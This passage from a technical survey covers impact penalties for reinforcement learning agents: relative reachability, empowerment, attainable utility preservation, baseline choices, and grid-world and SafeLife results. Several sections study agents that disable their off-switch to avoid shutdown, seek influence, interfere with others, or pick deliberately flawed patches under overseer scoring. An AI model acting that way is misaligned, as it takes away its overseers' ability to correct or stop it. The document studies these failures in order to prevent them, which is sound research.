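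### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed looking at every state instead of only the baseline. For each state s, they compare how reachable s is from the baseline b with how reachable it is from the current state x, and count only losses:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 ).

Their original formula is a plain sum. Dividing by the number of states |S| makes it an average between 0 and 1, which only changes the scale of the weight β.

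In the vase room without discounting, all five states are reachable from L and also from R, so going round costs 0. Only Lb and Rb are reachable from Rb. Breaking the vase has cut off three states out of five and costs 3/5 = 0.6. With γ = 0.9 the comparison looks like this:

| Target state | From L (baseline) | From R | From Rb | Loss after going round | Loss after going straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
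| L | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Lb | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rb | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.056 | 0.542 |

The robot that goes around the vase now gets a small penalty just for having moved. Most of the penalty is for being two steps from where it started. The rest, oddly, is for being one step further from the state in which it stands on the right beside a broken vase, because the measure gives that state the same weight as any other.

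Suppose the designer subtracts β times the penalty once, on arrival, without discounting it. If the reachabilities are not discounted either, going straight is worth 0.9 − 0.6β and going round is worth 0.81. The robot therefore goes round the vase once β exceeds 0.15, even though the formula has no term for vases. With γ = 0.9 in the reachabilities, the two values are 0.9 − 0.542β and 0.81 − 0.056β, and the robot goes round once β exceeds about 0.185. If the penalty is discounted along with the reward, as in the first toy example, the thresholds become 0.167 and 0.203.

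If an obstacle blocks the way round, M and R are out of reach from the start. Breaking the vase then cuts off only L, and the undiscounted penalty drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The robot goes through the vase if β is below 4.5, so any weight between 0.15 and 4.5 gives the behaviour the designer wanted in both rooms. But the penalty for breaking the same vase has fallen to a third because the robot could have done less with it intact, even though the vase may matter just as much to its owner.

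Discounting matters most for repairable damage. If the robot could glue the vase together, the undiscounted measure would not penalize breaking it. The discounted measure still would, because states with a whole vase would take more steps to reach.

In the box grid, Krakovna and colleagues compared undiscounted relative reachability with two other penalties. Relative reachability produced the detour, and the full hidden score of 43, for weights between 0.05 and 2. A penalty on the unreachability of the starting state failed at every weight. A penalty on how far the agent and the box were from their original positions also failed at every weight, because moving the box right incurs the same penalty as moving it down and the short path gets the agent to the goal sooner. The agents computed their penalties with full knowledge of the grid. Krakovna and colleagues also tested the measure with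 different baselines, since the choice of baseline matters when something other than the agent can change the world.

Relative reachability does grow with each further irreversible act, but the growth soon becomes tiny. Krakovna and colleagues use an example with two vases and four states, one for each combination of whole and broken. Breaking one vase cuts off two states of the four, and breaking the other then cuts off one more, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.75. With n vases there are 2^n combinations, and breaking k of them costs

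1 − 2^−k.

This is the same curve on which Armstrong's summed probability changes leveled off. In a room with a hundred vases, an agent whose task requires it to break ten therefore has almost no reason to spare the rest, and the "what the hell effect" gradually returns. A larger β would restore the incentive, but it would also stop the agent from breaking the first vase, even when the task requires it.

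### Empowerment

A logarithm would make every vase count equally. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable combinations, so the logarithm to base 2 of that number falls by exactly 1 each time. An older measure, empowerment, works this way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking why people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Their answer is that it is good to be prepared and to keep one's options open. Formally, the empowerment of state x over n steps is

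max I(A; S_n),

where A is the sequence of the agent's n actions, S_n is the state that results, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions at random. I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the result. An agent that can bring about any one of N distinguishable states with certainty has log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, and an agent whose actions change nothing has none.

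In the vase room, a robot starting in L or R can end up in any of the five states after two steps, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. From Rb it can reach two states, which gives 1 bit. Shortening the horizon to one step lowers the value for L to 1.58 bits but leaves the value for Rb at 1 bit.

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising empowerment, so that an agent would avoid positions from which it could easily do harm. They saw difficulties with this, and the vase room illustrates one. Breaking the vase leaves the robot with less empowerment than going round it, so the penalty gives the robot a further reason to break the vase. Rewarding empowerment would protect the vase, but agents that maximise empowerment tend to seek positions of great influence.

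A designer could try to avoid both problems by penalising only a drop in empowerment below the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that an agent could then offset a lost option by creating a new one. In their example, an agent destroys a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. If the vase offers as many possibilities as the sushi did, empowerment is unchanged and the agent receives no penalty. Suppose an action closes off eight states and opens eight others. Empowerment is 3 bits before and after, but relative reachability counts all eight losses because max(…, 0) prevents gains from cancelling them.

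A more refined definition of empowerment has the same problem. The version in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything that has happened before it, which can only raise the empowerment value. But it still measures how much influence the agent has, regardless of which states it can influence.

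A drawback of ignoring gains is that relative reachability doesn't penalize an agent for acquiring the keys to every room in the building, since the agent loses no options by doing so. Krakovna also acknowledges that people may care about some effects that don't reduce anyone's future options.

### The number of pairs

Eysenbach and colleagues could learn unreachability for simulated robots because it depends on the reachability of only one target state. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. The vase room has 25 pairs, but a room with a hundred positions for the robot and twenty vases, each whole or broken, has about a hundred million states and 10^16 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure isn't practical beyond grid worlds.

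They propose comparing the reachability of a limited set of representative states instead. They also define a softer version, which gives partial credit for getting close to a target:

R_δ(x; y) = max_π Σ_k (1 − γ) · γ^k · E[ e^−δ(s_k, y) ].

Here s_k is the state after k steps, and δ(s_k, y) is its distance from the target state y, so the credit is 1 at the target and falls as the distance grows. If every state other than y counts as infinitely far away, this measure reduces to ordinary reachability. The designer has to choose the distance, and the result depends on how they describe states.

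Learning agents face a further difficulty because they don't know all the states when they begin. Krakovna and colleagues concede that such an agent would receive no penalty for cutting off states it hasn't discovered, so side effects would still happen during training. A robot might break the vase before finding a way around it.

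## Measuring change in the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability requires a lot of computation and penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for increasing or decreasing how well it could pursue a set of goals other than its own.

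"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" treats writing a reward function as a repeated exchange in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward. A mistake does little harm if the agent can still do well under the corrected reward. But if a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, correcting its reward a minute later doesn't help. Because nobody knows the corrected reward in advance, the agent protects its ability to pursue a number of other reward functions that stand in for it.

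### The penalty and its scale

The stand-ins are auxiliary rewards R_1, …, R_n, which the agent uses to measure its impact but does not pursue. The Q-value Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i, the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for the no-op, the definitions are

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

R_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

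where r is the task reward and λ is the weight.

The penalty is divided by a scale term because the size of the Q-values is arbitrary. The designer can set the scale to the penalty for some mild action or, if the auxiliary rewards are all positive, to the agent's total ability after a no-op, Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of that total. Turner and colleagues used the total in their grid worlds, where reaching the goal usually ends the episode. When the episode ends, all the auxiliary values drop to zero, so the fraction is exactly 1 and a goal worth 1 yields 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes its task. A designer can start with λ above 1 and lower it until the agent does something useful.

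Turner and colleagues also prove that if the designer multiplies the task reward by c, multiplying λ by c leaves the best policy unchanged. They prove a second result for the case where the scale is the penalty for a mild action. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by c and adding a constant b then leaves the penalty divided by the scale unchanged. Each Q_i becomes cQ_i + b/(1 − γ), the constants cancel in the differences, and both the penalty and the scale grow by the factor c.

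The other scale lacks part of this protection because it is a sum of Q-values, in which b does not cancel. For example, if γ = 0.996 and the task never ends, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward adds 250 to every Q-value. If the original rewards were between 0 and 1, no Q-value was above 250, so the denominator at least doubles and the penalty falls by at least half, even though the goals have not changed. Neither scale sets the relative weights of the auxiliary goals, so a goal that gives a reward of 10 where the others give 1 has ten times their influence.

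### Learning the penalty

An agent can learn all these values by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates and corrects them after every step. When action a has led from s to s′, the agent computes for each auxiliary reward the target

R_i(s, a) + γ · max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′)

and moves its estimate of Q_i(s, a) part of the way towards it. It makes the same correction for R_AUP, using its current auxiliary estimates to compute the penalty.

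The agent is therefore learning to maximise a reward that keeps changing. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge with probability 1. Ordinary Q-learning converges for each auxiliary reward. Once all n auxiliary estimates are within ε/2n of their limits, the penalty is within ε of its limit, because each of its n terms contains two estimates. R_AUP therefore converges, and so does Q-learning on R_AUP. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, endless exploration and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. It does not cover damage the agent does while it is still learning.

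In the room with twenty vases, an agent with five auxiliary goals and five actions needs 2.5 billion Q-values, while relative reachability needs 10^16 reachabilities. The Q-values are still too many to store in a table, but a neural network can approximate them.

### One family of measures

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are two cases of one formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

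d(x; b) = Σ_i w_i · f( V_i(b) − V_i(x) ).

As before, x is the current state and b is the baseline. V_i is the value of a state according to source i, w_i is a weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty. Relative reachability has one source per state, V_i is the reachability of that state, and f(z) = max(z, 0). Attainable utility has one source per auxiliary reward, and f(z) = |z|. In both cases the weights turn the sum into an average. A designer can choose f independently of the other terms, for example to penalize absolute differences in reachability.

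With suitable auxiliary rewards, attainable utility becomes reachability. If reward i gives 1 the first time the agent arrives in state i and 0 at all other times, then the value of reward i is the reachability of state i.

In the vase room with γ = 0.9, the five state rewards change as follows:

| Reward for reaching | Value from L | Change after going round | Change after breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
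| L | 1 | −0.19 | −1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| R | 0.81 | +0.19 | −0.81 |
| Lb | 0.81 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Rb | 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Average loss | | 0.056 | 0.542 |
| Average absolute change | | 0.112 | 0.58 |

Counting gains hardly affects the penalty for breaking the vase but doubles the penalty for going round, because a robot on the right is closer to things on the right, and that now counts too. If the designer again subtracts the penalty once, on arrival, the robot goes round when λ exceeds about 0.19, almost the same threshold as before. But it now stops crossing at all once λ exceeds 7.2, compared with 14.5 under the loss-only measure. AUP itself penalizes every action separately, which raises the penalty for the detour further, to 0.076 for each half, or 0.152 in total.

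### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues argue that an agent should be penalised for becoming more capable because its designers must remain able to correct it. Suppose they are about to switch the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to pursue any goal. If it hides in the factory, it can attain more utility for every goal than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero in this case, so it would not discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. A penalty on absolute differences counts the whole increase against the robot. The same formula penalises a robot that switches itself off when nobody was going to, since it then loses everything it could have attained.

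Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent can disable its off-switch to reach its goal. When the penalties compared the agent's situation with one in which it had never acted, agents with absolute penalties left the switch alone, but agents with loss-only penalties disabled it, whether those penalties measured reachability or attainable utility. The result did not hold in another grid world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

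Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making changes people want. The formula also treats a supervisor's decision and an accident alike. If a shelf is about to fall on the robot, doing nothing again leaves it unable to attain anything, so the penalty for stepping aside is as large as the penalty for disabling the switch. In an interview with AXRP, Turner said that AUP helps, in somewhat narrow senses, to keep an agent's off-switch usable. He did not think it addressed manipulation, except where manipulating people is a way to gain power, and he would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible (open to correction).

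### A shutdown that comes one step later

The penalty as defined compares an action with a single no-op, so it misses some delayed effects. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch at step 1 or step 2. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is on. With γ = 0.9, staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and being off has a value of 0, so disabling the switch at step 1 should incur a penalty of 10.

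But Q(s, ∅) is the value of one no-op followed by the best policy for the auxiliary goal, and that policy disables the switch at step 2. The penalty therefore compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. Turner and colleagues value the second option at γ/(1 − γ) = 9, which makes the penalty only 1. Even this seems too high, because the agent is still on during the no-op and should earn 1 for that step too. Both options are then worth 10, and the penalty is 0.

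They fix this by simulating a longer wait, which they call a rollout. One simulated agent disables the switch and then does nothing for several steps, while the other does nothing throughout. The method then compares their attainable utilities at the end of the wait. The first agent is still on, with a value of 10, and the second is off, with a value of 0, so the penalty is correctly 10. Rollouts require a model of the environment. Turner and colleagues' agent that lacked such a model disabled its switch unless λ was above 1.

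A comparison at one later moment still misses what happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore average over the whole rollout, giving the state k steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γ^k. In this example the waiting agent has a value of 10 at first, because it could still disable the switch, and 0 from the next step on. Its average is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the penalty is 9.

### Five random goals

The auxiliary goals need not resemble the true objective. In the grid experiments, Turner and colleagues made each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agents trained for 6,000 episodes, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if they caused the side effect the level was built to test. The default was 30 random goals, but five were enough in the world with the box and the corner. The hope, which Turner (2022) describes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*,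 is that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals may also keep its ability to pursue the right one.

Turner and colleagues attribute the result to a correlation between the best attainable values for different goals. If these values were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble the true objective. In everyday life, these values are clearly linked. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they wanted to do there.

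In the vase room, if the robot is very patient (γ close to 1), the value of a random goal depends almost entirely on the best state the robot can reach, because it can go there and stay. It can reach five states from L, but only two after breaking the vase. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the value of a random goal whenever the best of the five states has an intact vase, which happens with probability 3/5. The probability that none of five random goals loses value is 0.4^5, or about 1%. Going round the vase barely lowers the value of any goal.

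The same calculation shows where random goals would fail. If an action cuts off only one state in a thousand, a random goal has a 1/1000 chance of registering the loss, and five goals together miss it more than 99% of the time. People may care far more about that one state than about the others. The fraction of states an action cuts off also depends on how the designer describes the world. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an atmosphere, which a designer could describe by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule. Turner replied that auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward should generally work pretty well. He and his colleagues had also suggested reusing the Q-functions an agent learned on earlier tasks. An agent that has learned to handle vases, clean and operate machinery could then be careful about all three on its next job.

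Filan also asked why the measure tracks what the robot can do, when a broken vase seems to be a loss to its owner. Turner replied that a person's possible actions are hard to write down. He added that people's losses are limited if they can still redirect the robot and it can still do the right thing. That reasoning uses the robot's abilities as a proxy for people's, but the two don't always match, and an agent might exploit the mismatch by working through a helper agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly criticizes AUP for protecting the agent's own options. It instead proposes a constraint on harm to the person in the agent's care, which takes priority over the agent's other aims.

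### SafeLife

Each grid world had a few dozen states and one possible side effect. For a harder test, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Patterns can be stable, or can spread chaotically once something touches them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that relative reachability and AUP both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

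*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests an agent that sees a window of 25 by 25 cells, moves about, and creates or destroys cells next to it. The task reward is for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, and does not depend on what happens to the green patterns already there. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

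Random rewards for individual states were no longer practical, because an agent could not learn their Q-values among billions of states. Instead the agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, and this number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning its Q-values and 3.9 million more learning the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, on the task reward alone:

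| Task | Task reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, with random sources of new cells | 111% | 39% |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

Surprisingly, the penalty raised the task reward in two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that it worked as a shaping reward and helped the agent learn. The results also varied with the randomly generated levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward and just over half its side effects.

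Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in the last two tasks, probably because nothing in those levels changes by itself, so the penalty nearly coincides with the score. But it earned less reward, and in the levels with random sources of new cells, the agent wandered about and usually earned none. AUP is more lenient towards changes that the agent can reverse. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, no auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 can change in value by more than

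(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

With the study's γ of 0.97, this is 1 for a single step, about 8.7 for ten steps, and at most 33.3 for permanent changes.

Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, although using more had helped in the small grids. Turner and colleagues had no explanation for this. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values of λ it stopped moving. Most of the tests reused the eight levels on which the agent had trained. When every episode took place in a new level, agents caused more side effects, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO at every setting tried.

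### Uses since 2025

More recent work has kept the form of the penalty but changed what goes into it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the penalty one of five parts of an agent's utility. The others are deference to a human, a working off-switch, truthfulness and the task. Low impact ranks fourth and the task last, and their weights differ so much that no gain in the task can outweigh an avoidable impact. In the one-round game for which Nayebi proves exact results, the agent therefore proposes an action and waits for permission.

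Nayebi's agent can't observe the whole state, so it compares averages over what it believes:

(1/k) · Σ_i | E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i] |,

where b is its present belief about the state, b′ is its belief after acting, and u_1, …, u_k are auxiliary utilities. These score the state directly. A lost option therefore shows up only if one of the functions describes it, as one does for whether the off-switch works.

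Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents. They note that AUP requires the agent to compute optimal Q-values, has no principled way to set λ, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, which may be smaller language models, and add up how far each score for an action differs from the score for a cautious default. After each action they adjust the weight:

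λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the tolerated rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to make up for one harmful action, which is what holds the long-run rate near one in twenty.

They tested this on 300 real programming problems. For each problem, an agent offered three patches. The quickest was the default, and the most thorough contained a deliberate security flaw about half the time. With a target of 5%, the method chose a flawed patch in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems, only slightly more than the 12.0% solved by always taking the default. Always taking the most thorough patch solved 29.0% but chose a flawed patch in 55.0% of cases. In text-based games, the method reduced ethical violations with a smaller loss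 of reward.

The absolute value is harder to justify here than in AUP. A patch that the overseers consider safer than the default is still penalized, because its scores differ from the default's. The guarantee also assumes that somebody observes the harm after each action and that the default is harmless. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method that controls a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after something has gone wrong.

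## Choosing what to compare against

Every impact measure compares the agent's effects with a baseline, and the same deviation measure can make an agent careful or meddlesome depending on which baseline the designer picks. Researchers have mostly considered three. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, where the number in brackets is the time from which the agent does nothing, they are as follows at time t:

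- The starting-state baseline, s_0, is the state in which the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline, s_t^(0), is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, s_t^(t−1), is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then taken the no-op.

According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline makes a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people's purposes. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited those purposes when the agent arrived. Initial inaction assumes that processes already under way will make the world suit them if the agent doesn't interfere. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

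In the vase room, only the agent changes anything, so the starting-state and initial inaction baselines are identical. They differ as soon as something other than the agent changes the environment.

### Taking sushi from a diner

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world set in a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a diner eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

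Nobody can uneat the sushi, so the meal makes the starting state unreachable. An agent with the starting-state baseline therefore pays a penalty for something the diner did. Take a version with two states, "whole" and "eaten". If the agent does nothing, the sushi is eaten at the next step, but if it takes the dish away, the sushi stays whole. Both states are reachable from "whole", but only one is reachable from "eaten", so undiscounted relative reachability is 0.5 after the meal. With a weight of β and γ = 0.9, leaving the diner alone costs

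0.5β × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5β

in total, and taking the food costs nothing.

This behaviour is interference, and Krakovna and colleagues gave it a formal definition in 2020. Let r_aux be whatever the designer adds to the task reward to make the agent careful, such as −β times a deviation measure. Let π′ be the baseline policy, for example always taking the no-op. Now remove the task reward, so that a policy π is worth only

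W_π(s_0) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_aux(s_t) ].

There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int satisfies

W_π_int(s_0) > W_π′(s_0).

In the two-state restaurant, W is −4.5β for doing nothing and 0 for taking the sushi, so the incentive exists.

The initial inaction baseline removes this incentive to interfere. The baseline state changes to "eaten" when the actual state does, so an agent that leaves the diner alone receives no penalty. In a deterministic environment, this works for any deviation measure that is never negative and is zero for identical states, because the baseline policy then has a total penalty of zero and no policy can have a lower one.

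The definition treats every departure from the default as interference unless it serves the task, so an agent that puts out a fire nobody told it about would count as interfering. Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) replied to a commenter on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause.

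Chance events make the filtering harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where, if the agent does nothing, a person walks in and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other nine. If the baseline averages over all cases, the vase breaks with probability 0.1. An agent that always stopped the person and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would match that average. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want a baseline with the same chance events as the actual run, but they see no clear way to compute one outside a simulator.

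Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn of the opposite danger in chaotic environments, where any two runs soon differ. Comparing single runs there penalises almost every action, so the agent does best by staying idle. They suggest comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. That would help with chaos, but the vase-breaking agent could again match the averages.

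### Putting the rescued vase back

The characteristic failure of initial inaction is offsetting. Suppose the conveyor belt carries a vase instead of the sushi, the vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so once the agent has rescued it, the actual world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays whole, and the agent may be penalized at every step. It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

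Suppose the penalty counts absolute changes in undiscounted reachability, and the states are again "whole" and "broken". The agent then receives a penalty of 0.5β for each step the vase is whole. It collected its reward when it rescued the vase and cannot lose that reward, so even a tiny β makes it return the vase. If the penalty counts only losses of reachability, the agent has no incentive to return the vase, because it can still reach "broken" from "whole" at any time. Discounting restores the incentive, since reaching "broken" takes time and the delay counts as a small loss.

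Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, in the same step in which it earns the reward. At the next step, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so keeping it brings no further penalty, while putting it back would be penalized as a new deviation.

### A vase dropped from a tower

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects because it only accounts for the agent's last action. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had taken the no-op in the last step, so checking whether the vase is broken never reveals a difference from the baseline.

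The remedy is the inaction rollout from the off-switch example, which simulates a run of no-ops from both the actual state and the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first simulation and stays whole in the second. With the weights that Krakovna and colleagues use, the rollout value of a state s is

RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_i(s after k no-ops).

They then use the difference in rollout values where the original measures use the difference in V_i. If I(s) is the state after one no-op, a computer can find the rollout value from

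RV_i(s) = (1 − γ) · V_i(s) + γ · RV_i(I(s)).

(The recursion printed in the paper multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which doesn't match the sum. A constant value of 1 would come out as 0.11 at γ = 0.9.)

Measures based on reachability can detect the loss in the tower case without a rollout. Nobody can catch the vase, so states with a whole vase become unreachable as soon as the agent lets go. The belt case is harder and does need a rollout. Suppose the agent puts a whole vase on a belt and the vase will break two steps later. The agent could still take it off, so a whole vase is just as reachable as before, and a comparison without rollouts gives a loss of zero. In the rollout, the reachability of a whole vase is 1 for the first two steps and 0 after that. The rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 in the baseline, so the loss is 0.81.

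In general, a total loss that arrives after k steps counts for γ^k. A vase that breaks after twenty steps counts for 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and 0.82 at γ = 0.99. So the discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent has to be careful.

Lindner and colleagues object that the rollout assumes the agent will never act again. A robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing in such a simulation, so the penalty includes a fall that the robot would have avoided. They propose simulating another policy after the action, such as the one the agent is currently following.

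### The open door

Rollouts detect a delayed effect when the agent sets it in motion, but they don't give the agent a reason to prevent it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. Closing the door would save the vase but takes one more step.

Let the reward for reaching the store be 1, with γ = 0.9. Leaving the door open takes two steps in all and is worth 0.81 before penalties. Closing it takes three steps and is worth 0.729. With the stepwise baseline, the rollout at the moment of opening predicts a broken vase, so the agent pays some penalty c. It pays c on either route, because the rollout assumes that it will do nothing about the door. One step later the open door is part of the baseline and the vase is going to break by default. Walking away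 therefore adds no penalty, and the agent compares

- leaving the door open: 0.81 − c
- closing it: 0.729 − c.

The agent leaves the door open however heavily the penalty is weighted. If the penalty counts absolute changes, closing the door increases it, because the vase then survives when it would have broken by default.

The initial inaction baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had stayed at home with the door closed, leaving the vase intact. If the agent receives a penalty of β once, on arrival, for a broken vase, then leaving the door open is worth 0.81 × (1 − β). The agent closes the door whenever β is above 0.1.

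In Vika's more alarming version, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and once it is moving, the no-op keeps it moving, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, the collision is the default, so running the light adds no penalty, and braking would probably incur one.

Krakovna and colleagues also count closing the door and braking as offsetting, because both undo something the agent did earlier. These actions differ from putting the vase back on the belt in the purpose of the earlier action. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, whereas it took the vase off the belt to save it. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds of offsetting, while the initial inaction baseline encourages both.

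### Nine combinations on four grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied whether reachability was discounted (a discount factor of 0.99 or 1) and whether the penalty counted only losses or absolute changes. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning did not converge.

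The agents used tabular Q-learning. They estimated reachability from the transitions they had seen, but used a perfect model to predict the effect of each no-op. Exploration fell steadily to zero over 9,000 episodes and stayed there for another 1,000. For each penalty on each grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that the best possible behaviour scores 1 and the undesired behaviour scores 0.

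Three of the grids are the sushi belt, the vase belt, and the box that the agent can push into a corner. The fourth, which comes from Turner and colleagues, has an off-switch that the agent can disable. "Pass" in the table means that the agent avoided the undesired behaviour:

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | unreachability | pass | pass | fail | pass |
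| Starting state | relative reachability or attainable utility | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Initial inaction | unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Initial inaction | unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Initial inaction | relative reachability, losses only, discounted | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Initial inaction | relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | pass | pass | pass | fail |
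| Initial inaction | attainable utility, losses only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
| Initial inaction | relative reachability or attainable utility, absolute changes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | unreachability | pass | pass | fail | not tested |
| Stepwise inaction | relative reachability or attainable utility | pass | pass | pass | not tested |

The baseline explains most of the results on the two belts. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi grid, because their agents took the diner's food. Unreachability passed there only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty never varied. On the vase grid, most penalties with the initial inaction baseline led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions were the undiscounted penalties on losses, which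 were zero for a reversible rescue, and attainable utility with losses only, which avoided this some of the time, probably because of convergence problems.

On the box grid, only the deviation measure affected the results. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because it gives the maximum penalty for pushing the box in either direction.

The off-switch grid has no results for the stepwise baseline because the rollout code assumed a deterministic environment. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. With the initial-inaction baseline, the result depended on whether the penalty counted gains in ability.

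A pass in this study is limited evidence for a penalty, for two reasons. First, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid and 0.98 on the vase grid, so these grids test whether a penalty causes harm itself. Only the box grid, where the agent with no penalty scored 0, and the off-switch grid test whether a penalty prevents harm. Second, the penalty's weight was chosen using the hidden score, so a pass shows that some weight works, but a designer without a hidden score would still have to find it.

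### Seven agents on five grids

Turner and colleagues compared the full AUP agent with four versions that each changed one part, relative reachability in its original form (initial inaction, losses only, a weight of 0.2), and a plain Q-learner. The full agent used the stepwise baseline, absolute changes and rollouts. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its grid, and its weight λ was 0.67.

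Each grid had one possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
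| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
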